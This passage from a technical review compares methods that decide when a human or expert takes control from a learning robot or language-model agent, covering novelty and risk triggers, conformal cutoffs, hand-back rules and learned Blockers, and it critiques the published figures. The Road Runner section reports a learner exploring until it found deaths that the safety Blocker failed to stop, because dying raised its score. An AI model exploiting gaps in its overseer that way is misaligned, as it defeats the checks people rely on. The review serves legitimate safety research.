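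On a harder block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts and HG-DAgger in 56, although ThriftyDAgger again had more human data. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that this machine gate can match a human gate for a single robot, but weak evidence that it is better.

### Three robots and a real cable

In a user study by Hoque and colleagues, ten people each supervised three simulated arms on the peg task, using four methods in random order. With the machine gates, people played a card-matching game until a chime called them to a robot. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and had no game to play. Each session lasted 350 steps.

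| Method | Tasks the robots completed | Takeovers | Card pairs found | Time controlling robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 | 365 s |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 | 415 s |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | no game | 533 s |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 448 s |

The number of tasks completed typically varied by about two between people, so a lead of four is large even with ten participants. People also reported less mental effort and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. The study supports using ThriftyDAgger for short sessions with three robots on this task, but it can't show how people would cope with thirty robots or an eight-hour shift. Different cutoffs for SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger might also have narrowed the gap.

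The team also trained a surgical robot to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. Without help, ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10 and behaviour cloning's in none. These results are enough to show that takeovers helped, but a difference of two successes is almost no evidence about which gate is better. With a human available, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15 attempts.

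### When the scores are wrong

The copies of a policy can agree and still be wrong, as TS2C's ten networks can. Suppose every demonstration used a peg of the same height. All five copies may learn to release the ring at that height, and will all still do so when the peg is shorter. Resampling the data does not help, because no demonstration includes a shorter peg.

Copies can also disagree in a familiar state. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can pass a round obstacle on either side. If the demonstrations include both routes, some copies may go left and others right, so the variance is high. For EnsembleDAgger this is worse than an unnecessary request, because the average of left and right leads into the obstacle. Menda and colleagues assume that the expert mostly has one preferred action.

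The risk score is least reliable in new states, where Q_G extrapolates from data about other situations. Hoque and colleagues therefore trust it only near its training data and rely on the novelty trigger elsewhere. But the two scores are trained on overlapping data. If the copies wrongly agree in a new state, the risk score may be wrong too and leave the learner in control. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also notes that this kind of method depends on the accuracy of both estimates.

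### Using a diffusion policy's own error

Many newer robots use a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a sequence of actions remains. During training, the network learns to remove noise that has been added to the expert's actions. Such a policy can learn that going left and going right are both good without averaging them.

Diff-DAgger uses the training error of this network as its trigger. At each decision, the program adds noise to the actions the policy has just proposed and measures the network's error in removing it. The error should be low for either route around the obstacle, because both resemble the training data, and high in a state that the data do not cover. The expert takes over if the error exceeds a quantile of the errors on the training data, usually the 99th percentile, for K decisions in a row, where K was 2 in most tasks.

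The waiting rule strongly affects how often false alarms occur. If 1% of ordinary decisions exceed the cutoff and a run contains 100 independent decisions, 63% of normal runs would include a false alarm. Requiring two consecutive decisions to exceed the cutoff reduces this to about 1%. On a real robot, neighbouring decisions are not independent, so the actual reduction is smaller.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the triggers could predict failure in learners that succeeded about half the time. In the pushing task, the demonstrations came from two experts that turned the object in opposite directions.

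| Task and trigger | Failing runs with an alarm | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking, Diff-DAgger | 88% | 77% |
| Stacking, EnsembleDAgger | 81% | 31% |
| Stacking, ThriftyDAgger | 95% | 21% |
| Pushing, Diff-DAgger | 100% | 52% |
| Pushing, EnsembleDAgger | 29% | 90% |
| Pushing, ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 66% |

The older triggers raised an alarm in most successful stacking runs and missed many failures in pushing. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two experts' different routes made the ensemble's variance high throughout the training data, so unfamiliar states no longer stood out. The published accuracies of both older methods on a third task, plugging in a charger, are impossible given their detection rates, so the paper's average improvement of 39% in failure prediction is doubtful.

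Diff-DAgger also trained better learners. With camera images and the same number of expert demonstrations, its learner plugged in the charger in 84% of attempts, compared with 47% for ThriftyDAgger and 49% for behaviour cloning. On pushing with two experts, the success rates were 79%, 68% and 71%. ThriftyDAgger did slightly worse than behaviour cloning on both tasks, so an interactive method with a poor trigger can be worse than recording more demonstrations. On two tasks with a real robot, the team compared Diff-DAgger only with behaviour cloning. Diff-DAgger succeeded in 80% of attempts against 60% on one task, and 95% against 80% on the other, with 20 attempts each.

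### Cutoffs with a statistical guarantee

*Conformal prediction* chooses a cutoff that puts a known limit on the rate of one kind of error. Suppose a robot has completed 99 successful runs, and the program records the highest alarm score in each. The cutoff is the 95th smallest of these 99 scores. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the cutoff only if it lands in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the run is at most 5%. This limit holds for any score, even one that predicts failure poorly.

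*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this in which the cutoff changes during the run, since a score that is normal while reaching for an object may be abnormal while holding it. The guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs but not missed failures, so even a useless score that never rises during a failure would satisfy it.

The detector's accuracy, averaged equally over successes and failures, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages use the best-performing score in each setting, so a designer who has to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 76% of failures and 76% of successes, and 10 runs in 100 fail. It then raises about 8 correct alarms and 22 false ones, which is a lot of interruptions for a human supervisor.

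The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. When the researchers gave a towel-folding robot a crumpled towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, cutoffs from the original setting sometimes marked nearly every successful run as a failure. Calibrating on successful runs in the new setting helped, but a robot that often fails there may have few of them. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) also sets its alarm cutoff from successful runs.

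Training breaks the assumption in a different way, because the learner changes. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, acknowledge that their guarantee is only an ideal for this reason. Their method, CRSAIL, doesn't use an ensemble. It measures a state's novelty by its distance to the fifth-nearest state in the expert's data. It lets the learner finish each episode, then asks the expert to label the states beyond a cutoff distance. This saves the expert's time but offers no protection while the robot is moving.

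The cutoff is set once, from the states that the first learner visits, and then kept fixed. As the expert's data grow, fewer states lie beyond the cutoff, and the learner gradually stops asking questions. If the cutoff were recalculated, the learner would keep asking about roughly the same share of states, however good it became. This is also a concern with ThriftyDAgger, which updates its cutoffs repeatedly.

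CRSAIL needed about a third as many labels as ThriftyDAgger on a simulated double pendulum, and about half as many as EnsembleDAgger on a pushing task. It needed a third more labels than ThriftyDAgger on a hopping robot. The expert there often fell over, so even states on the way to a fall counted as familiar. The nominal rate was a poor predictor of how many labels the expert actually gave. Firouzkouhi and colleagues set it to 93% on the double pendulum, but the expert labelled only about 3% as many states as under DAgger.

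### Adjusting the cutoff during a run

A trigger can also correct itself whenever the expert acts. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, do this in a method called ConformalDAgger. The program keeps an interval around the learner's action that should contain the expert's action, and requests help when the interval becomes too wide. In simplified form, each time the expert acts, the width w changes to

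w + (λ/p)·(miss − α).

Here *miss* is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, λ sets the step size, and p is the probability of seeing the expert's action at that step. With α = 0.1, a miss widens the interval by 0.9 units and a hit narrows it by 0.1, so the two balance when one action in ten is a miss. Dividing by p makes up for the steps when the expert's action isn't seen.

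In the long run, the share of misses approaches α, even if the expert or the surroundings change. Because the program observes only some of the expert's actions, this guarantee can hold only on average over which ones it observes. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the guarantee concerns the long run, while real robot runs are finite. The guarantee covers predictions of the expert's action and does not limit accidents or requests for help.

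The main test used a simulated expert that changed where it wanted a robot to put a cup. An ensemble is badly suited to detecting this change because the states look familiar and all its copies still agree on the old place. After the change, the expert's share of control rose from about 20% to 60% under ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% under EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's learner also adapted faster. The methods performed about equally well when the expert did not change. A test on a real robot arm gave a similar result when the human teacher switched from wiping a whiteboard in straight lines to zigzags.

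A robot can sometimes resolve high uncertainty by asking a question instead of handing over control. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a diffusion policy proposes several courses of action, and a second model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model then evaluates which outcomes fit the instruction, with "none of the above" always an option. Conformal prediction turns these evaluations into a short list. If the list holds one action, the robot carries it out. If it holds several, the robot asks a question, such as which hole the user meant. If it holds only "none of the above", a human takes control and the policy learns from the correction.

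The calibration scores each practice task by its worst step, so the guarantee covers a whole task. With an error limit of 10%, the list contains the right option at every step in at least 90% of tasks. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods without calibration. Answering a question takes the user a few seconds, whereas a takeover means steering the arm by hand, so separating the two saves effort compared with using a single novelty score. The 90% figure holds only for tasks like those used in calibration, and every correction that retrains the policy changes the actions it proposes.

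## When to hand control back

Control can flip back and forth every few steps if it returns to the agent as soon as the score that started the takeover falls below the cutoff. The score is often only just below the cutoff at that point, so the next small change can start another takeover. This switching wastes a human expert's time and gives the learner only fragments of a recovery to copy.

### Two cutoffs instead of one

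Suppose a switch computes a risk score at every step, and the expert takes over when the score is above 0.5. The table shows who acts at each step under two rules, one that returns control to the learner as soon as the score is 0.5 or lower and one that waits until the score is below 0.2.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
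| One cutoff (0.5) | learner | expert | learner | expert | learner | learner | learner |
| Two cutoffs (0.5 and 0.2) | learner | expert | expert | expert | expert | expert | learner |

The single cutoff gives two takeovers of one step each, and the pair of cutoffs gives one takeover of five steps. Engineers call using separate cutoffs *hysteresis*. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works the same way. The example uses the same scores for both rules, although in a real run the scores would depend on who had been in control.

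Some safety systems never hand control back. One is the traditional Simplex design, in which a verified backup program takes over when the main program proposes an action from which the backup might not be able to recover. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the main program, which is a learning agent. While the backup is in control, the learner keeps proposing actions, a simulator predicts where each would lead, and the learner trains on the results, with a penalty for proposals that would have triggered a takeover.

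One paper tested two rules for handing control back. For a simulated pendulum and an artificial pancreas, the program simulated the learner for a set number of steps and handed back control only if no new takeover would occur in that time. For a rover driving among obstacles, it handed back control once the rover was far enough from the boundary where takeovers start. Under both rules, the learner doesn't regain control as soon as the reason for a takeover is gone. The exact number of steps or distance made little difference in these experiments.

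Phan and colleagues point out that the return rule does not affect safety in their design, because the takeover test starts again as soon as the learner has control. This depends on a backup that can respond within one step. If the expert is a person who needs several seconds to respond, handing control back too early can cause an accident.

### When a longer takeover is cheaper

Supervisor burden is B = C·(L + I), where C is the number of takeovers, I is the number of expert steps in each, and L is the delay, in steps, for switching to the expert and back. In the example, the single cutoff leads to two one-step takeovers, which take 2·(L + 1) = 2L + 2 steps of the expert's time, while the pair of cutoffs leads to one five-step takeover, which takes L + 5. The single longer takeover takes less of the expert's time once L exceeds 3 steps. With a delay of 10 steps, the totals are 22 steps for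 the single cutoff and 15 for the pair.

An earlier version of the formula, in *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), counts the change to the expert and the change back separately, so its delay is half of L. The paper's example compares ten takeovers of two actions each with two takeovers of ten actions each. Both involve 20 actions, but the first requires 20 changes of control and the second only 4. If each change takes as long as 5 actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

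### LazyDAgger

SafeDAgger uses its prediction of disagreement both to start and to end a takeover. The prediction is unnecessary during the takeover, because the program can compare the human's action with the one the learner proposes. A wrong prediction can also end the takeover before the human has solved the problem.

LazyDAgger starts a takeover in the same way but ends it only when the measured difference falls below a second cutoff, which is normally lower than the first. It also adds random noise to the human's actions before the robot carries them out, but stores the intended actions. The noise pushes the robot into slightly different states, so the human demonstrates corrections from more of them.

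The first tests used three simulated walking and running robots, a trained program as the expert, and three training runs per method. LazyDAgger's learner matched or outperformed those from the other methods. The last column shows the published delays converted to L, which covers both changes of control.

| Robot | Reduction in changes of control, compared with SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger has the lower burden if L exceeds |
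|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 79% | 0 steps |
| Walker2D | 56% | 8.6 steps |
| Ant | 46% | 15.2 steps |

On Ant, SafeDAgger needed far fewer expert actions, but its learner performed worse.

Hoque and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The learner did worse on all three robots without the noise, and worse on two of them when the program used the prediction instead of the measured difference to decide when to return control. Both versions used fewer expert actions, so having less data may explain some of the loss.

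A test with a real two-armed robot gives clearer evidence about the return rule. The robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up and fold it into a triangle. It learned from 20 demonstrations and then worked without further training or added noise. A person helped on request by clicking on a camera image. The table shows totals over ten attempts for each rule.

| Rule for ending a takeover | Successful attempts | Changes of control | Human actions | Robot actions |
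|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted difference (SafeDAgger) | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| Measured difference (LazyDAgger) | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

If the two rules were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. In five of its failures, SafeDAgger ran out of actions because the human kept losing control before the cloth was past the difficult part. LazyDAgger needed 9 more human actions but 32 fewer changes of control, so its burden is lower whenever L is more than about half an action.

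This improvement came from measuring the difference during the takeover instead of predicting it. Hysteresis cannot explain it, because the two cutoffs were equal in the cloth experiment. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot never requested help, so a different rule for returning control would not have prevented them.

The return cutoff also needs tuning. Hoque and colleagues start with equal takeover and return cutoffs, then lower the return cutoff until takeovers are long enough. Each new setting requires another experiment and more of the expert's time. In their simulations, lowering the return cutoff raised both the learner's reward and the expert's burden, but changing the takeover cutoff had a larger effect.

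Later methods set the return rule from data. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* returns control when the difference between the two actions is no larger than its average over the human's recorded steps. ThriftyDAgger has a similar test and also requires the estimated risk of failure to be below the median for states the learner has visited. With a budget of 1%, its risk trigger responds to the riskiest 1% of states, but the learner gets control back only in the safer half, and this wide gap leads to long takeovers.

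### The burden in published experiments

For the peg task, Hoque and colleagues report the average number of takeovers and human steps per successful training episode. The human steps are totals for the episode, so they equal C·I, and the burden is C·L plus that total.

| Method | Takeovers | Human steps | Burden at L = 2 | Burden at L = 8 | Burden at L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 50.9 | 97.6 |
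| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 24.9 | 42.4 |

SafeDAgger's takeovers lasted about 5 steps on average, a tenth as long as ThriftyDAgger's. ThriftyDAgger burdens the human less only when L, the time it takes to switch control, exceeds about 8 steps. People in the three-robot user study took roughly two seconds per action, so 8 steps is about 16 seconds. Someone already at the controls can switch faster than that, but someone who has to walk over to the robot probably can't.

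LazyDAgger appears to need the least human effort in the table, and would continue to do so until L reached about 52 steps. But these averages leave out the time people spent on episodes that failed. During training, with the human's help, LazyDAgger completed 37 of 67 episodes, SafeDAgger 48 of 73 and ThriftyDAgger 76 of 86. If all the human effort is divided by the number of completed episodes, ThriftyDAgger needs less effort than SafeDAgger once L exceeds about 4 steps instead of 8, and less than LazyDAgger once L exceeds about 25 steps instead of 52.

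Longer takeovers can require fewer human steps in total. On the block-stacking task, SafeDAgger needed 5.00 takeovers and 40.5 human steps per successful episode, while ThriftyDAgger needed 1.33 takeovers and 35.4 steps. ThriftyDAgger therefore had the lower burden even with no delay. In the user study, SafeDAgger needed 234 human steps per session and ThriftyDAgger needed 179. Participants complained that SafeDAgger repeatedly gave them control in very similar states, which happens when control returns to the agent before the problem is solved.

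### DASH-OPD

Switching control takes almost no effort when the expert is a program, but the timing still affects what the learner experiences. *DASH-OPD* (July 2026) applies hysteresis to *on-policy distillation*, a way of training a small language model with a larger one. The small model carries out a task over many turns, and the large model scores every token (word fragment) the small model writes. Training then shifts the small model's probabilities towards the large model's.

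In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the expert assigned lower and lower probability to the learner's words as an attempt went on, even after 200 training steps. They conclude that distribution shift makes the expert's guidance unreliable in later turns, but the same pattern would appear if the expert were right and the learner's actions were getting worse.

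Guided-OPD chooses at random whether the expert or the learner takes each turn, as DAgger does for each step. The probability of choosing the expert falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training. When it is one half, control switches about every two turns on average, whether or not the learner is in trouble.

DASH-OPD decides from the two models' probabilities. After a learner's turn, it computes

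d = average of [log π(token) − log π_E(token)] over the tokens that state the action.

If the learner gives each token a probability of 0.8 and the expert gives it 0.2, d is log 4, or about 1.39. After an expert's turn, the program swaps the two models' probabilities. In both cases, a high d means the other model would have been unlikely to choose the action. To get the signal z, the program subtracts the average d of the same model's earlier turns in the same attempt, then divides by the standard deviation.

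The signals add up to two running totals:

drift = max(drift + z, 0) after a learner's turn

recovery = max(recovery − z, 0) after an expert's turn.

The expert takes over when drift exceeds a tenth of the maximum number of turns, and the learner gets control back when recovery exceeds a third of the drift threshold. For a shopping task with at most 15 turns, the thresholds are 1.5 for drift and 0.5 for recovery. Drift and recovery are running totals, and each resets to zero when it triggers a switch.

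Suppose both models have already acted several times, drift is at zero, and the learner's next three signals are 0.9, −0.4 and 1.2. Drift goes to 0.9, 0.5 and then 1.7. The expert takes over because drift is now above the threshold of 1.5, although no single signal reached it. If the expert's first signal is −0.7, recovery rises to 0.7. That is above the 0.5 needed to return control, but a takeover must last at least two turns, so the expert continues. A second signal of 0.1 lowers recovery to 0.6, which is still above 0.5, so the learner gets control back.

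Lowering the return threshold delays the hand-back in LazyDAgger but brings it forward in DASH-OPD. In LazyDAgger, the difference must fall below the threshold before control returns, while in DASH-OPD the evidence of recovery must rise above it. The minimum length and the need to build up evidence again after each switch prevent rapid switching in DASH-OPD.

This protection is weak early in an attempt. A model's first turn always has a signal of zero. Its second is compared with only one earlier turn, which has no variance, so the program divides by its minimum value of 0.001. By the published formula, a change of 0.01 in d then gives the largest permitted signal, 10, which is enough to force a switch in either direction.

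If the learner stalls, repeating the same action or receiving the same observation for three turns in a row, the expert takes over regardless of drift. The expert also starts some attempts, and the share it starts falls linearly from all of them at the beginning of training to none at the end.

### Results and ablations for DASH-OPD

The tests used learners with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and an expert with 30 billion. The learners trained on three text-based benchmarks: online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and laboratory experiments (ScienceWorld). Each cell gives the result for the smaller learner and then the larger one, each working alone after training. The second row gives the best result from any of the five rival methods, counting different versions of a method separately.

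| Version | WebShop score | ALFWorld success | ScienceWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-OPD | 43.5 / 42.8 | 32.9% / 41.2% | 38.5 / 51.0 |
| Best rival | 37.5 / 38.8 | 30.7% / 37.6% | 35.9 / 47.7 |
| Guided-OPD | 33.2 / 35.8 | 28.5% / 33.6% | 32.1 / 46.1 |
| No expert turns | 32.0 / 35.1 | 26.3% / 36.5% | 27.2 / 43.7 |
| Expert never hands back | 32.3 / 35.7 | 27.7% / 36.1% | 32.1 / 46.9 |
| Signals not added up over turns | 35.9 / 34.1 | 28.8% / 35.0% | 34.0 / 45.4 |
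| No trigger for stalled progress | 39.8 / 40.4 | 32.9% / 39.1% | 37.0 / 46.1 |
| No minimum takeover length | 41.2 / 39.6 | 30.3% / 39.8% | 37.6 / 47.7 |

The fifth row is the best evidence that handing control back matters. When the expert kept control until the end of the attempt, the learners did barely better on WebShop and ALFWorld than learners trained with no expert turns. Adding up the signals over several turns also helped in every column. The minimum length and the trigger for stalled progress mostly had smaller effects.

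The size of the improvement is less certain, because each method had only one training run per setting. In a different comparison, *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guided-OPD's success rate on WebShop had a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points across three runs. DASH-OPD's lead over Guided-OPD in WebShop success was only 3 points for each learner. DASH-OPD's first place on every benchmark with both learners is more convincing than any single gap.

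DASH-OPD switched control 49–74% less often than Guided-OPD. After a hand-back, the learner kept control for an average of 3 to 4 turns on WebShop, 5 on ScienceWorld and 8 to 12 on ALFWorld. DASH-OPD interprets this as a sign that the expert's help restored the learner's independence. But the same rule decides when the next takeover starts, so a long stretch shows only that the rule did not trigger a takeover, and the learner may still have been making mistakes.

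About half of the takeovers ended after exactly two expert turns, the minimum. About 40% began after exactly three learner turns, the same number of repeated turns that counts as stalled progress. The fixed limits may therefore have determined many of the switches, although the published counts do not show which trigger caused each one.

### What long takeovers buy and what they cost

A long takeover can show the learner a complete recovery. If the expert only pulls a jammed ring off the peg and then hands back control, the learner sees how to free the ring but not how to line it up with the peg again.

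Zhang and colleagues measured how often a language model (the learner) cannot finish what a stronger one (the expert) has started. They took decisions where the two disagreed strongly, carried out the expert's action, and let each model continue from the result. In about a fifth of these decisions, the expert usually completed the task and the learner rarely did. Handing control back after that one action would probably have wasted the expert's help. Checking whether the two agree on the next action can miss this problem, because the learner may know the next step and still be unable to finish.

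Long takeovers leave the learner with less practice. In successful training episodes on the peg task, ThriftyDAgger's learner took an average of 60.0 steps itself, compared with 88.8 for SafeDAgger's. The learner's own steps reveal its mistakes, whereas towards the end of a long takeover the expert may only be demonstrating what the learner can already do.

A program can test directly whether the learner is ready if it can copy the current situation and let the learner continue in the copy. The return rule that simulates several steps ahead does this for a pendulum. Zhang and colleagues use such trial continuations to decide which of the expert's advice to emphasise in training, which adds 42–48% overhead to each training step. The same continuations could also test whether to hand control back. A physical robot's situation can't be copied exactly, so its program has to rely on indirect signs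 such as agreement and estimated risk, or on learned value estimates like those in UniIntervene++.

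## How to learn the switch from data

Most of the switches described so far compare a score with a cutoff. A designer chooses what to measure, and the program at most learns to estimate it. A program can also learn the decision itself, from records of when a person stepped in, from people's ratings of its requests for help, or from what happens when the learner or the expert is in control. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on human-AI collaboration and found nine with learned rules for intervening and six with fixed rules or thresholds.

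### Copying a person's decisions

Saunders and colleagues used the most direct method in three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would have caused a catastrophe. A catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

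The program stored each state and proposed action with a label for whether the person had blocked the action. The team then paused the game and trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to predict this label from the screen image and the action. After that, the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker in the person's place. The team calls this scheme Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL).

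In HIRL, the person only has to see a catastrophe coming and name an action that averts it. No one has to describe the danger in writing, and the person doesn't need to be good at the game. This works because a player could avoid all three catastrophes at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, since the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

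The Blocker outputs a number between 0 and 1 and stops an action if the number exceeds a threshold. A missed catastrophe is far worse than an unnecessary block, so the designer starts with a very low threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, for example, the Blocker would stop a harmless move towards the lower half of the Pong court that scores 0.04, and the learner might never get to play properly. The designer then raises the threshold gradually until the learner can learn the task. This finds roughly the strictest threshold that the task allows, but does not show that the threshold is safe. If a move that the game requires scores higher than some catastrophic move, no threshold can both let the learner play and stop every catastrophe.

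In Pong and Space Invaders there were no catastrophes, and the learner still played well. Without oversight, it caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner the death rate fell fiftyfold, from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but did not reach the goal of zero.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner kept deaths rare for most of the training and then failed. The learner kept exploring until it reached situations unlike those in the Blocker's data, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Dying could raise the score in this game, so training rewarded the learner for finding deaths the Blocker failed to prevent. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

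### Why the Blocker stays on

In Pong, the Blocker was still needed after the learner had mastered the game. The learner proposed a catastrophic move about once in 80 episodes, even though it received a large penalty for every blocked action. Saunders and colleagues looked for the cause by switching off further learning, and by making the learner always choose its most probable action.

| How the learner chose actions | Catastrophic proposals per episode, still learning | Catastrophic proposals per episode, learning off |
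|---|---|---|
| At random, following its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Proposals of catastrophic moves became rarer only when learning stopped, which suggests that the network was forgetting the penalty. Once catastrophes are rare, recent data contain almost no examples of the penalty, so further training can overwrite what the network learned about catastrophes. The probability that the trained policy gave to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. In a related test, learners that were penalized but not blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games.

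HIRL therefore keeps the Blocker on permanently, but one Blocker can serve several learners. The Pong Blocker stopped learners with other designs from causing any catastrophes, including a learner that had been rewarded in earlier training for entering the forbidden zone.

### What a Blocker costs in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time with a simple formula:

C = t · ρ · N

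Here t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low because the untrained learner kept attempting catastrophes. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the learner had been that careful from the start, it would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds to collect the 120 examples that taught the network that the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

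Training a Blocker thus takes more human time when the learner is safer. It also takes more when dangers appear late in a task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, which would take a person at least a year to watch. They suggest that learners could seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. The person could also rest while the learner is far from danger, but then a program would have to recognise every new kind of danger in time to call them back.

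Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to train a good Blocker with fewer labels. Their program first learned to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. To choose a move, it generated random sequences of actions, predicted the outcome of each and carried out the first action of the best one. A person blocked dangerous moves during this phase, and these labels trained the Blocker. They compared this Blocker with one trained on labels collected from an ordinary learner that made no predictions. They ran the test in a small grid world where the agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water.

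| Steps with human labels | Correct decisions, planning agent | Correct decisions, ordinary learner | Dangerous moves caught, planning agent | Dangerous moves caught, ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 57% | 100% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 78% | 100% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

Prakash and colleagues write that their Blocker also caught more dangerous moves on average, but their figures average 98% for the planning agent and 98.5% for the ordinary learner. The improvement was that the Blocker made fewer unnecessary blocks. After 1,000 labelled steps, 81% of blocks were correct for the planning agent, compared with 70% for the ordinary learner.

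In full training runs on the island, the ordinary learner stepped into the water 188 times without a Blocker and 157 times with one. The planning method did so 100 times without a Blocker and 22 times with one, so planning accounted for much of the gain. The 22 accidents happened even though the Blocker, after the same 1,000 labelled steps, had caught every dangerous move in its test. Either the test was too small to reveal rare misses, or the agent later reached states that the test did not cover.

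### Learning from ratings

A Blocker also copies the person's mistakes. People who have to decide in real time get tired, react late over a slow connection, or step in too early because an obstacle looks close. *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, describes a method called AGSA in which the program instead decides when to call for help, and the person judges that decision afterwards. The person does not have to watch between calls.

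In each call, the person first rates whether the situation needed help, then controls the machine for a fixed number of steps, and finally says whether this takeover went better than, worse than or about the same as their last one. The method assumes that people make these judgements more accurately than they control the machine.

From the comparisons, the program learns an estimated reward for every state and action. If the estimated rewards add up to A over the new takeover and to B over the previous one, the predicted probability that the person prefers the new one is

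e^A / (e^A + e^B).

With A = 2 and B = 1 this is 73%. The program adjusts its reward estimates until the predictions fit the person's answers.

The switch then receives a reward of its own, which is the rating plus a small multiple of the estimated rewards that follow. The *gating value function* Q_g(s, call) is the expected discounted sum of these rewards if the program calls the person now, and Q_g(s, wait) is the same sum if it leaves the learner in control. The rule is

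T(s) = 1 if Q_g(s, call) > Q_g(s, wait), otherwise T(s) = 0.

Because the function adds up later rewards, it can account for effects that a rating of the present moment leaves out. Suppose a car is drifting slowly towards the outside of a bend. Waiting may look harmless, but Q_g(s, wait) will be low if waiting usually leads to a call three steps later, when even a good driver struggles to recover.

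AGSA also protects the learner from poor demonstrations because the learner never copies the person's actions. Instead, it receives a penalty for the step before each takeover. The next section covers training methods of this kind.

Xue, An and Yan prove that the mixed policy's return is at least that of the better of the two drivers, minus 2e/(1 − γ)², where e is the largest error in the estimated reward. The theorem covers a switch that learns from the comparisons alone. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies e by 20,000, so an error of 0.001 allows a loss of 20 points out of 100. The person's answers cannot guarantee such accuracy, because all takeovers have the same length and raising every estimated reward by the same amount therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

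### How AGSA performed

The first experiments used three simulated walking robots, with programs in place of the human experts. These programs performed at about 20%, 50% or 100% of the best possible level. AGSA had the highest score in eight of the nine combinations of robot and skill level. The most useful comparison changes only the switch and keeps AGSA's way of training the learner. In the table, 100 is roughly the level of an expert policy, and each figure is an average over four runs at each of the three skill levels.

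| Switch | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 94 | 118 | 87 |
| AGSA without ratings | 82 | 100 | 85 |
| AGSA without comparisons | 72 | 36 | 83 |
| Copies the person's decisions to intervene | 90 | 6 | 77 |
| Variance of an ensemble | 81 | 18 | 22 |

Copying decisions did almost as well as AGSA on Hopper but failed on Walker2d. The comparisons contributed more than the ratings on all three robots. Lengthening takeovers from the usual 4 steps to 10 lowered the Hopper score to 31.

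The experimental setup favoured the method in one respect. The simulated people controlled the robots imperfectly, but their comparisons came from the true reward and their ratings from value estimates. They therefore had very good judgement despite their clumsy control, as AGSA assumes.

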